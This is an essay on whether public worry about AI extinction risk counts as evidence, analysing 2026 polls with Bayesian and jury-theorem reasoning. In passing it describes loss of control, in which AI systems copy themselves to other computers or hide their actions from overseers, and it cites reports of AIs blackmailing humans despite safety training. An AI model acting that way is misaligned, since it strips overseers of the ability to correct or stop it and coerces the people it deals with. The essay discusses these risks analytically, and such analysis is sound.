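# How much evidential weight public intuitions about AI risk deserve

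## Public worry about AI as possible evidence

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of 30 September, found that nearly three in four American adults are concerned that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could threaten human survival. Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Should someone with no settled view of the danger think it more likely after reading those numbers, and if so, by how much?

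Some people's beliefs are better evidence than others. If most households on a street report that the tap water tastes of metal, a newcomer has good reason to suspect the pipes. But if most of them think the number 7 is due to win the lottery, the newcomer learns how the neighbours think without getting any evidence about the draw. Public worry about AI could be like either case, and both views have defenders in the AI debate.

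An expert on a subject is someone who has professional training in it or works in it, and a lay person is anyone else, so the same person can be an expert on one subject and a lay person on another. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), presumably knows more about hauling freight than any AI researcher does, but he is a lay person on whether engineers could shut down an AI system that worked against them. A public intuition is a judgement that many lay people hold without having worked through technical arguments for it. Its evidential weight is how much learning that people hold it should change one's probability that it is true. A true belief can still have no evidential weight if people would have held it even if it were false.

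### What the worry is about, and why nobody can check it yet

The main danger in dispute is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop or correct them. An ordinary software failure does not count, because somebody notices the fault and switches the program off. In a loss of control, that remedy fails, for example because the system has copied itself to other computers or hidden its actions from the people who check it.

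In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, gives newcomers a two-step case for concern. Many experts believe that people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that humans will be unable to control them. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a longer, specialist version. They argue that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence (a system that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. The short version omits the claims about goals, which are the subject of much of the technical dispute.

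The Quinnipiac question covered more than loss of control, since people using AI could also threaten human survival. In the same survey, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, so the headline figure does not measure how many people fear loss of control in particular.

One can normally test a group's worries by waiting to see what happens, but that is hard with the worry that AI will wipe out humanity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, backed him and put the probability that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. If the decade passes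 safely, that will barely help us decide between an estimate of 10% and an estimate of zero, because even the 10% estimate implies a 90% chance of safety. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be alive to use it.

Smaller events provide a little evidence. The Center for AI Safety cites AIs that blackmailed humans despite safety training, though that falls well short of a system that nobody can stop. So neither the public nor specialists have a track record on this question, and anyone deciding whether to trust the worry has to ask how people formed it.

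### The case that the worry is noise

On what might be called the noise view, the public would be about as frightened of AI even if AI were perfectly safe. Films are an obvious possible source of that fear. Theusch brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", when talking to the Associated Press about AI, and said that people relate to it. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the theme to films that followed the atomic bombs of 1945, including *Godzilla*, and argues that their story of uncontrolled science still shapes thinking in unhelpful ways. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by AI researchers and published in Noema in 2023, calls rogue superintelligence a familiar Hollywood plot and warns that it would distract the public from surveillance and disinformation.

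Films can shape how people picture AI risk, but they do less to explain why people would take it seriously now, four decades after *The Terminator*. The noise view attributes this to news coverage and to statements from the industry and its critics. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* blames news coverage that gives existential risk most of the attention, along with critics who use fear to push for extreme measures. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, attributes the anxious discussion of that September to the Anthropic employees' posts. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the posts had no basis, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents a Politico poll as a sign that the public believes what AI leaders say about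 their own products. Ball makes the broadest claim, that the industry has "groomed" people for years to respond with awe by drawing on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines.

In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, the columnist Josh Hammer (2026) cites the same Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. He calls the result a "baseless moral panic" and sees a "sea change in less than a year". His evidence for the change is poor, because the earlier poll he compares it with asked instead whether people favoured data centres.

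Even if these writers are right about where the worry came from, it would be second-hand but not necessarily false. If people are afraid because Hubinger is afraid, their fear is as well founded as Hubinger's reasons and adds no evidence to them. That explanation also fits poorly with another Quinnipiac result, that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may well believe a confession from someone they distrust, but they hardly take the industry's word in general.

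In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson attributes public worry about AI mostly to a general fear of the future, an explanation that does not depend on the news. Drawing on four decades among futurists and their audiences, he reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Usually they avoid this discomfort by believing that such futures are science fiction and can't really happen. In his view, chatbots that pass for human undermined that belief and set off a fear that any vivid picture of the future would have produced. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes had they seen them coming, and he offers nuclear energy as a case in which they did see the change coming and "basically voted no".

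Hanson adds that our descendants would have come to hold values alien to ours even without AI, because cultures change, and they are changing faster. Yet people fear strange values in machines far more than in descendants, and when he asks them why, they cannot say much. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes the fear as partly prejudice against metal minds and partly fear of change, "inflamed by our ignorance" of what future AIs will be like. This argument is stronger than the one from films, because if he is right, people would have the same worry whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. But it rests largely on his own experience of audiences. His nuclear example is also weaker than he needs, since people dispute whether the public was wrong about nuclear energy.

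If public worry about AI is not evidence of real danger, it is a problem for leaders and communicators to manage. Hammer wants politicians to resist it, and praises President Trump for dismissing it as a "hoax". Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. People who think the danger is real can also treat the public as an audience to manage. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* advises those who want to persuade others of the danger. It warns them against sounding condescending or too certain, and assumes that their audience knows far less about AI safety than they do. On that view, the public may be right to worry, but its worry gives specialists no new evidence.

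### The case that the public has noticed something

The opposite view, called the signal view, is that many lay people have seen something real that specialists have reasons to overlook. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued since about 2017 that ordinary people grasp the case for AI risk easily. He bases this on informal conversations with Uber drivers, academics and people at social events. He thinks the reasoning is simply that anything cleverer than humans "can outsmart us and cause us trouble". The Center for AI Safety likewise describes the basic demands of AI safety as "little more than common sense", like wanting brakes on a car.

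People can grasp an argument without being right to accept it. For example, the idea that the sun goes round the earth is easy to grasp but false.

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he calls the key concerns "straightforward and sensible and widely supported" and describes seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment.

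The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence about the danger. Soares concedes that his sample is filtered in some ways. Praise from people who have just read a persuasive book shows that the book persuades, and national security professionals are not typical lay people. He also advises readers to tell doubters that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share the concern. That is reasonable to say, but a listener persuaded by it is deferring to experts rather than forming an independent judgment.

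The signal view must therefore also explain why the people closest to the technology would misjudge it. Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book. A researcher who quits an AI company gives up a six- or seven-figure salary and believes that quitting changes nothing, because another company will build the technology anyway. Founders of new ventures overestimate their chances. Selection also plays a part, since the people who thought in 2015 that controlling a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket did not found OpenAI. Engineers have also fooled themselves before, as Thomas Midgley did when he gave himself lead poisoning with the same lead he insisted was safe.

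One argument for giving weight to public worry is that insiders have grown used to the risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%, which is at least ten thousand times the bridge standard. Outsiders find this shocking, but insiders apparently do not. The comparison shows only that insiders tolerate more risk. Amodei's estimate is already high, and public alarm at it doesn't show that it is wrong. By contrast, the arguments from salary and selection, if sound, would show that insiders underestimate the risk.

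In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks this rule of thumb seems obvious, but that well-qualified commentators on AI neglect it. If he is right, lay people could do better than experts without knowing any computer science, simply by continuing to apply the rule.

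Some insiders share the public's worry. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that something complex is happening inside AI systems which "we can neither fully explain or predict", and calls this inherently very scary.

Two facts count against the signal view. First, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on later models months ahead, so insiders see the newest evidence first. Because lay people see less, the best case for their judgement has to be that they have less reason to ignore the risks. Second, Yudkowsky himself observes, in a 2006 passage that he and Soares quote, that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer diagnosis discuss the extinction of humanity "with perfect calm". Intuitions that don't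 respond to the largest stakes are poorly suited to measuring them, although one could reply that worry is stronger evidence when it overcomes such calm.

### Evidence, values and political facts

Public opinion can be evidence of how large a risk is, but it can also be a statement of what people value or will accept, or a political fact. The Quinnipiac result could therefore still matter to someone who thinks public opinion is only noise as evidence of risk. Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings.

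In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is close to conclusive evidence of what Americans want from their government, but almost no evidence about whether AI will escape control. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a million and someone who thinks it is 50% can both sincerely answer "extremely important", just as nearly everyone would say it is important that nuclear power stations do not melt down, however often they think meltdowns happen.

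The word "concerned" in the Quinnipiac question combines how likely people think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be. A respondent who applied Price's rule and put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. The 73% therefore partly reflects people's views about the stakes, and only the rest can be evidence about the probability.

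Campaigners sometimes cite the public's wishes but rely on experts to judge the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts want to ban it.

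A public view has political consequences whether or not it is correct. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which surveys American opinion, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that public approval and trust have a "ripple effect" on what policymakers prioritise. Hammer thinks the worry is baseless, but he warned in September 2026 that an Ohio Republican could lose a Senate seat over support for data centres. He has good reason to heed the polls without accepting that the worry is justified.

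To judge how much evidence public worry about AI provides, one has to establish what people believe, calculate what a poll of those beliefs can show, and examine what influences lay judgements of risk and how often they have been right. One can then separate the claims about AI that lay people are well placed to judge from the rest, and compare their judgements with those of experts. The answers partly determine what to tell the public about the risk and how much say the public should have.

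## What the public believes and how far polls can show it

In September 2026, Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans had followed the news of those calls. The Quinnipiac survey came out at the end of that month, so its respondents answered while the danger of AI was in the headlines.

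### The polls of September 2026

Politico's poll, like Quinnipiac's, asked about human survival. The London firm Public First conducted it online between 13 and 15 September, with 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Those shares add up to the 63% that Hammer called a moral panic. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

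Neither Politico's question nor Quinnipiac's was only about loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) comes closer, reporting that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac result that only 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents than about human misuse, because Quinnipiac made people choose. Someone very worried about both still had to pick one, so the share who worry about autonomous AI at all can be much larger than 33%.

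The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

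NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. YouGov uses volunteers and weights their answers so that the group matches adult citizens in age, education, past vote and other characteristics. It reports a margin of 3.8 points for a sample of about 1,100. Both margins mostly reflect chance differences in who ended up in the sample. They do not include the effect of question wording, which can change a result by tens of points.

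### How opinion has moved

Our World in Data points out that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys are snapshots. The most useful American figures on extinction come from asking people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In 2023 YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording. At the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) found 45% among 1,099 adult citizens. After three years of very fast progress in AI, and before the warnings of September, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been in 2023.

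Gallup (2026) reports that broader attitudes to AI also cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September, the share was 53%. A month of extinction warnings apparently did not change people's expectations of everyday harm, which suggests that they treat the two as separate matters.

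Some reported rises are too small to mean much. The "new high" in the Reuters headline was the 39% of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36%. The September poll alone had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change could easily be sampling error.

Concern has also changed unevenly since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. If people had only been reacting to what AI systems did, conservatives' concern would probably have risen too. President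 Trump's dismissal of the danger may have kept conservatives from becoming more concerned, or dislike of Trump may have made liberals more concerned, but the polls can't show which explanation is right.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove the worry. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of all Americans and 48% of daily users are worried about AI. This counts a little against Hanson's suggestion that ignorance makes people more afraid, although using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people whether engineers could control a superintelligence.

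Since 2016, YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016. After six years of little alarm, the share jumped by 10 points in 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and senior figures in the field had just signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 17% of Americans chose AI on a similar question that year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, reports that worry in Britain has risen again. In both countries, worry has tended to rise when prominent people issued warnings. We would expect this pattern if the public takes its view from experts, but also if the warnings and the worry both respond to the same advances in AI.

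### How the answer depends on the question

The number of people who count as worried depends heavily on what they have to say to be counted, as two more American surveys show. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes one that the magazine The Argument ran among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the other, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three.

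| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
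| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is one of their top two political issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, yet their results differ by 28 points. Part of the gap arises because YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no view. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%. September's news may explain some of the rest, but not all of it, because even among liberals, YouGov's September figure was lower than Quinnipiac's national result. The wording probably matters too, because it takes much less to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac's phrase) than that it "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov's).

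In March 2026 YouGov also asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Anyone concerned that AI will do so should also be concerned that a technology will, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. It was 41%, four points lower. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the idea that some people become concerned about a danger when a pollster names it.

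Far fewer people say extinction is likely than say they are concerned. These answers are consistent, since people can be concerned about an unlikely disaster. In The Argument's poll, however, 25% of voters thought AI extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which is harder to explain. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Some may also have been thinking of a distant century, or may think voting can't help. But many of them may not believe extinction is likely in the way they believe their rent will go up.

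In YouGov's 2025 survey, 16% of respondents picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. This figure can understate worry about AI, because respondents had only three choices, and a person can think AI is quite dangerous and still think three other things are worse. It is therefore a mistake to attribute all higher figures to prompting. More respondents chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

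In an earlier survey that asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Answers also depend on the period asked about. An estimated 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Polls that ask for a probability, rather than using words like "concerned" and "likely", can still be summarized in different ways. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, discusses its earlier survey, which asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. One could fairly describe the same data as showing that the typical American sees a 15% chance of extinction, or that the most common view is that it almost certainly won't happen.

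In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a comparison group for a tournament of specialists and skilled forecasters, so it put the same questions to several hundred members of the public recruited through the online platform Prolific. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. At first, the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

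The institute then went back to the same people with a list of ten events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents now filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than the first answer.

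The two answers can't both be careful estimates of the same thing. One explanation is that people use small percentages to mean "possible but very unlikely", not as numerical estimates. Hardly anyone goes below 1% in conversation, so 1% or 2% is a natural way to express that. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

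The tiny probabilities among the list's examples could also have lowered people's estimates. When the institute ran a follow-up without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may be choosing the bottom of the list to say that they think the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, the figure of 1 in 30 million depends on where the institute happened to end its list.

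The experiment also changed two things at once, since respondents saw the examples and switched from percentages to odds. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagree about which change caused the result. One argues that it was the odds, because people meet percentages in elections and odds in lotteries, so "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "one in a thousand" like a high one. Another suspects the examples and proposes separating the two effects by giving one group the tiny probabilities as percentages and another group odds with only everyday examples.

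The answer of 1 in 30 million doesn't show that the public really believes the risk is that low. Taken literally, it would make extinction from AI by 2100 three times less likely than a given newborn becoming president, and few respondents had probably thought it through that far. The lower number also isn't more accurate just because it came second. Examples can help. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. But nobody knows the true value for extinction, and Karger says he does not yet know whether examples improve such guesses on average.

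Respondents to both versions judged, roughly, that extinction from AI is possible but unlikely. They may have held that view quite firmly without knowing what number to attach to it. The survey also dates from 2022 and used volunteers from one platform, so it is poor evidence of what Americans thought in 2026, but it is much better evidence about method. Because a change of format can divide the reported probability by 600,000, nobody should use a probability from a public survey to calculate risk.

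### Made-up answers, agreement and order

Some respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one, and then make up an answer on the spot. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. One would expect many of them in polls about extinction from AI. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 40% of Americans said they had little or no understanding of the issues surrounding AI, yet in April 2026 only 18% said they were not sure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race.

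In a 2023 YouGov survey, people rated nine possible causes of human extinction one by one, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 25% said the same of an alien invasion, and when YouGov asked people in 2025 to choose only three causes, just 2% included aliens. People evidently need little conviction to call a cause "somewhat likely". The figure for aliens roughly indicates how much agreement such a question will produce for almost any catastrophe, and the figure for AI was 19 points higher.

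Non-attitudes can hide worry as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that a fifth of Quinnipiac's respondents had no view and picked one of the four answers at random. Half of them, or 10% of the sample, would choose one of the two "concerned" answers. The rest of the 73% who said they were concerned would come from the 80% with a view, so 79% of people with a view would be concerned. Random answers pull a result towards 50%, so in this case they would hide some of the worry. Non-attitudes would inflate it only if people without a view leaned towards concern, perhaps because "somewhat concerned" sounds like the responsible thing to say about human extinction.

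Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. When the news site California Insider surveyed its own readers, 88% agreed that AI development is advancing faster than our ability to control it. That figure is nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion, because the readers chose to take part and the wording encouraged them to agree. The Associated Press and NORC avoided this bias by offering "too quickly", "too slowly" and "about the right pace" as alternatives. Pollsters can also mix supportive and critical statements, as YouGov (2026) did with five statements about AI in a poll for The Economist. Agreeing with all five reveals little about a person's view of AI.

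Even without agreement bias, poll results depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety. Much of the difference may come from whether people had a moderate option, rather than from the Institute being a campaign group.

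Earlier questions can also change later answers, which researchers call an order effect. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, the question about the end of the human race is the last of the thirty the firm published. If respondents answered them in that order, they had already rated their concern about ten possible harms from AI, from deepfakes to weapons, and said whether they would trust it with deadly force. Those questions could have made them more worried, or made extinction seem remote next to deepfakes, about which 63% were very concerned. Pollsters can test for an order effect by giving random halves of the sample different orders.

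### Working out what a poll supports

A reader who meets a headline about AI and public opinion can get most of the way with a few checks:

1. Find the exact question and ask what a person has to believe to give the answer in the headline.
2. Check which danger the question covers. Misuse by people, AI that acts on its own and AI in general are different things, and only AI that acts on its own comes close to loss of control.
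3. Look at what else respondents could have said, especially "not sure" and any moderate option. If they had to choose between dangers, the result is a ranking and does not show how many people worry about each.
4. Find a poll from about the same time that put the question differently, and keep only what both support.
5. For a trend, compare the same question over time and ignore changes that the margin of error could explain.
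6. Read a probability from the public as "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", unless people give a similar figure in another format.

On these tests, the polls of autumn 2026 are good evidence that most Americans are uneasy about AI and accept that it might endanger humanity. The CBS result also supports the claim that most worry about AI acting on its own. But these polls do not show that most Americans expect AI to end humanity, and The Argument's poll, a few months earlier, found that only 27% thought that likely.

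## Calculating how far a poll should move a belief

Americans' unease about AI should change someone's estimate of the danger only if the public would probably be calmer if AI were safe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, expresses this condition mathematically.

### The update in odds form

Let D be the claim that people will lose control of AI, and W the observation that most of the public is worried. Before any poll there are four possibilities: danger with worry, danger without worry, safety with worry, and safety without worry. A poll that finds widespread worry rules out the two without it. Danger with worry had a probability of P(D) × P(W if D), and safety with worry had a probability of P(not D) × P(W if not D). Dividing one by the other gives the new odds of danger:

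P(D) / P(not D) × P(W if D) / P(W if not D)

The part before the multiplication sign is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the poll. The part after it is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the worry is if AI is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if AI is safe. In short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that widespread worry had a 90% chance of arising if AI were dangerous and a 60% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. If a poll finds widespread worry, the odds become 1.5 to 19, and the probability rises to about 7.3%. If the public had an 85% chance of worrying even about safe AI, the ratio would be 90/85, or about 1.06, and the probability would rise only to about 5.3%.

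These inputs are illustrative, since nobody can rerun history with safe AI and poll the public again. But they show where the noise view and the signal view disagree. Supporters of both can accept that people would worry about dangerous AI, but they differ on how likely people would be to worry about safe AI. Hanson thinks any vivid picture of the future frightens people, so he in effect puts that chance close to 90%. Critch thinks ordinary people can see the danger for themselves, so he has to put it much lower. One guide to this number is how often people feared technologies that proved safe.

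Public calm would also have been evidence. If worry has a 90% chance of arising given danger and 60% given safety, calm has a 10% chance given danger and 40% given safety. Calm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and would have lowered the 5% to about 1.3%. So anyone who would have found a calm public reassuring has to treat a worried one as at least slight evidence of danger.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a poll result would be if AI were dangerous with how probable it would be if AI were safe. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned, but if 73% would have been concerned about safe AI too, the ratio is exactly 1. Dividing 73 by 27 to get 2.7 has no role in the calculation. A small minority can be much better evidence than a large majority. If one household in twenty on a street reports a smell of gas, there is probably a leak, because hardly anyone reports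 gas when there isn't one.

The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about human misuse of AI, and would have said they were concerned even if engineers could always switch an AI system off. So for loss of control, the two probabilities are closer together and the ratio is closer to 1.

### Why many weak opinions can add up

One lay person's worry is weak evidence, but weak evidence can accumulate. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann set out its two assumptions in *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The first is that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. The second is that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chance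 that another is. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

If each of 101 independent voters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Small differences in individual accuracy matter a great deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority of 17 voters is right more than 80% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but it takes 1,771 voters to reach that level if each is right 51% of the time.

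A poll shows the size of the margin as well as which side has the majority, and under these assumptions a large margin is very strong evidence. Each worried person multiplies the odds of danger by 55/45, and each unworried person divides them by the same amount. Suppose 73 of the 101 are worried and 28 are not. The margin of 45 multiplies the odds by more than 8,000, which raises our person's probability of danger from 5% to 99.8%.

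The answers of 101 non-specialists shouldn't settle the future of AI, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The poll results are further evidence of this. If every respondent had an independent 55% chance of being right, the share worried in a large poll would be about 55% if AI was dangerous and about 45% if it wasn't, and would almost never be 73%.

One possible fault is that people are right less than half the time. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* notes that adding voters then makes the majority less reliable. If each of the 101 people is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and someone who knew this should believe the opposite of what the majority said. But someone who thinks each person is equally likely to be right 55% or 45% of the time should expect the majority to be right half the time, and so should learn nothing from it. Researchers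 can measure how accurate lay crowds were on AI forecasts that have come due, but forecasts about loss of control have not.

People must be "right more than half the time" both when a technology is dangerous and when it is safe for the theorem to apply. Otherwise, someone who worries about every new technology would count as reliable just for being right about the dangerous ones. In the example that began with 90% and 60%, the public doesn't meet this condition, because people would probably worry even if AI were safe. Their worry is still weak evidence of danger, since they are more likely to worry if AI is dangerous, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a bigger crowd is more likely to be right.

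### Correlated errors

The more serious fault is assuming that people's errors are independent. Correlated errors are mistakes that people share because they draw on the same source or reason in the same way. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number is the effective number of opinions.

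To calculate it, suppose that n people each estimate a quantity. Their errors have the same variance v (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and every pair of errors has correlation r. If the errors were independent, averaging the estimates would reduce the variance to v/n. With correlation, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because people who err in the same direction don't cancel each other out. Now ask how many independent people, m, would do equally well. Setting v/m equal to that variance gives:

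m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| People asked | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 2,140 | 96 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 2,140 adults in the Associated Press poll count as about five independent people, and interviewing another million would add almost nothing. The poll still has a small margin of error because that describes how accurately it measures American opinion, whereas the effective number describes how much we can learn about AI from that opinion.

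Even specialists' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60, which would make the thirteen forecasts about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they measure correlation between forecasts, not between errors, and two good forecasters agree partly because they are both right.

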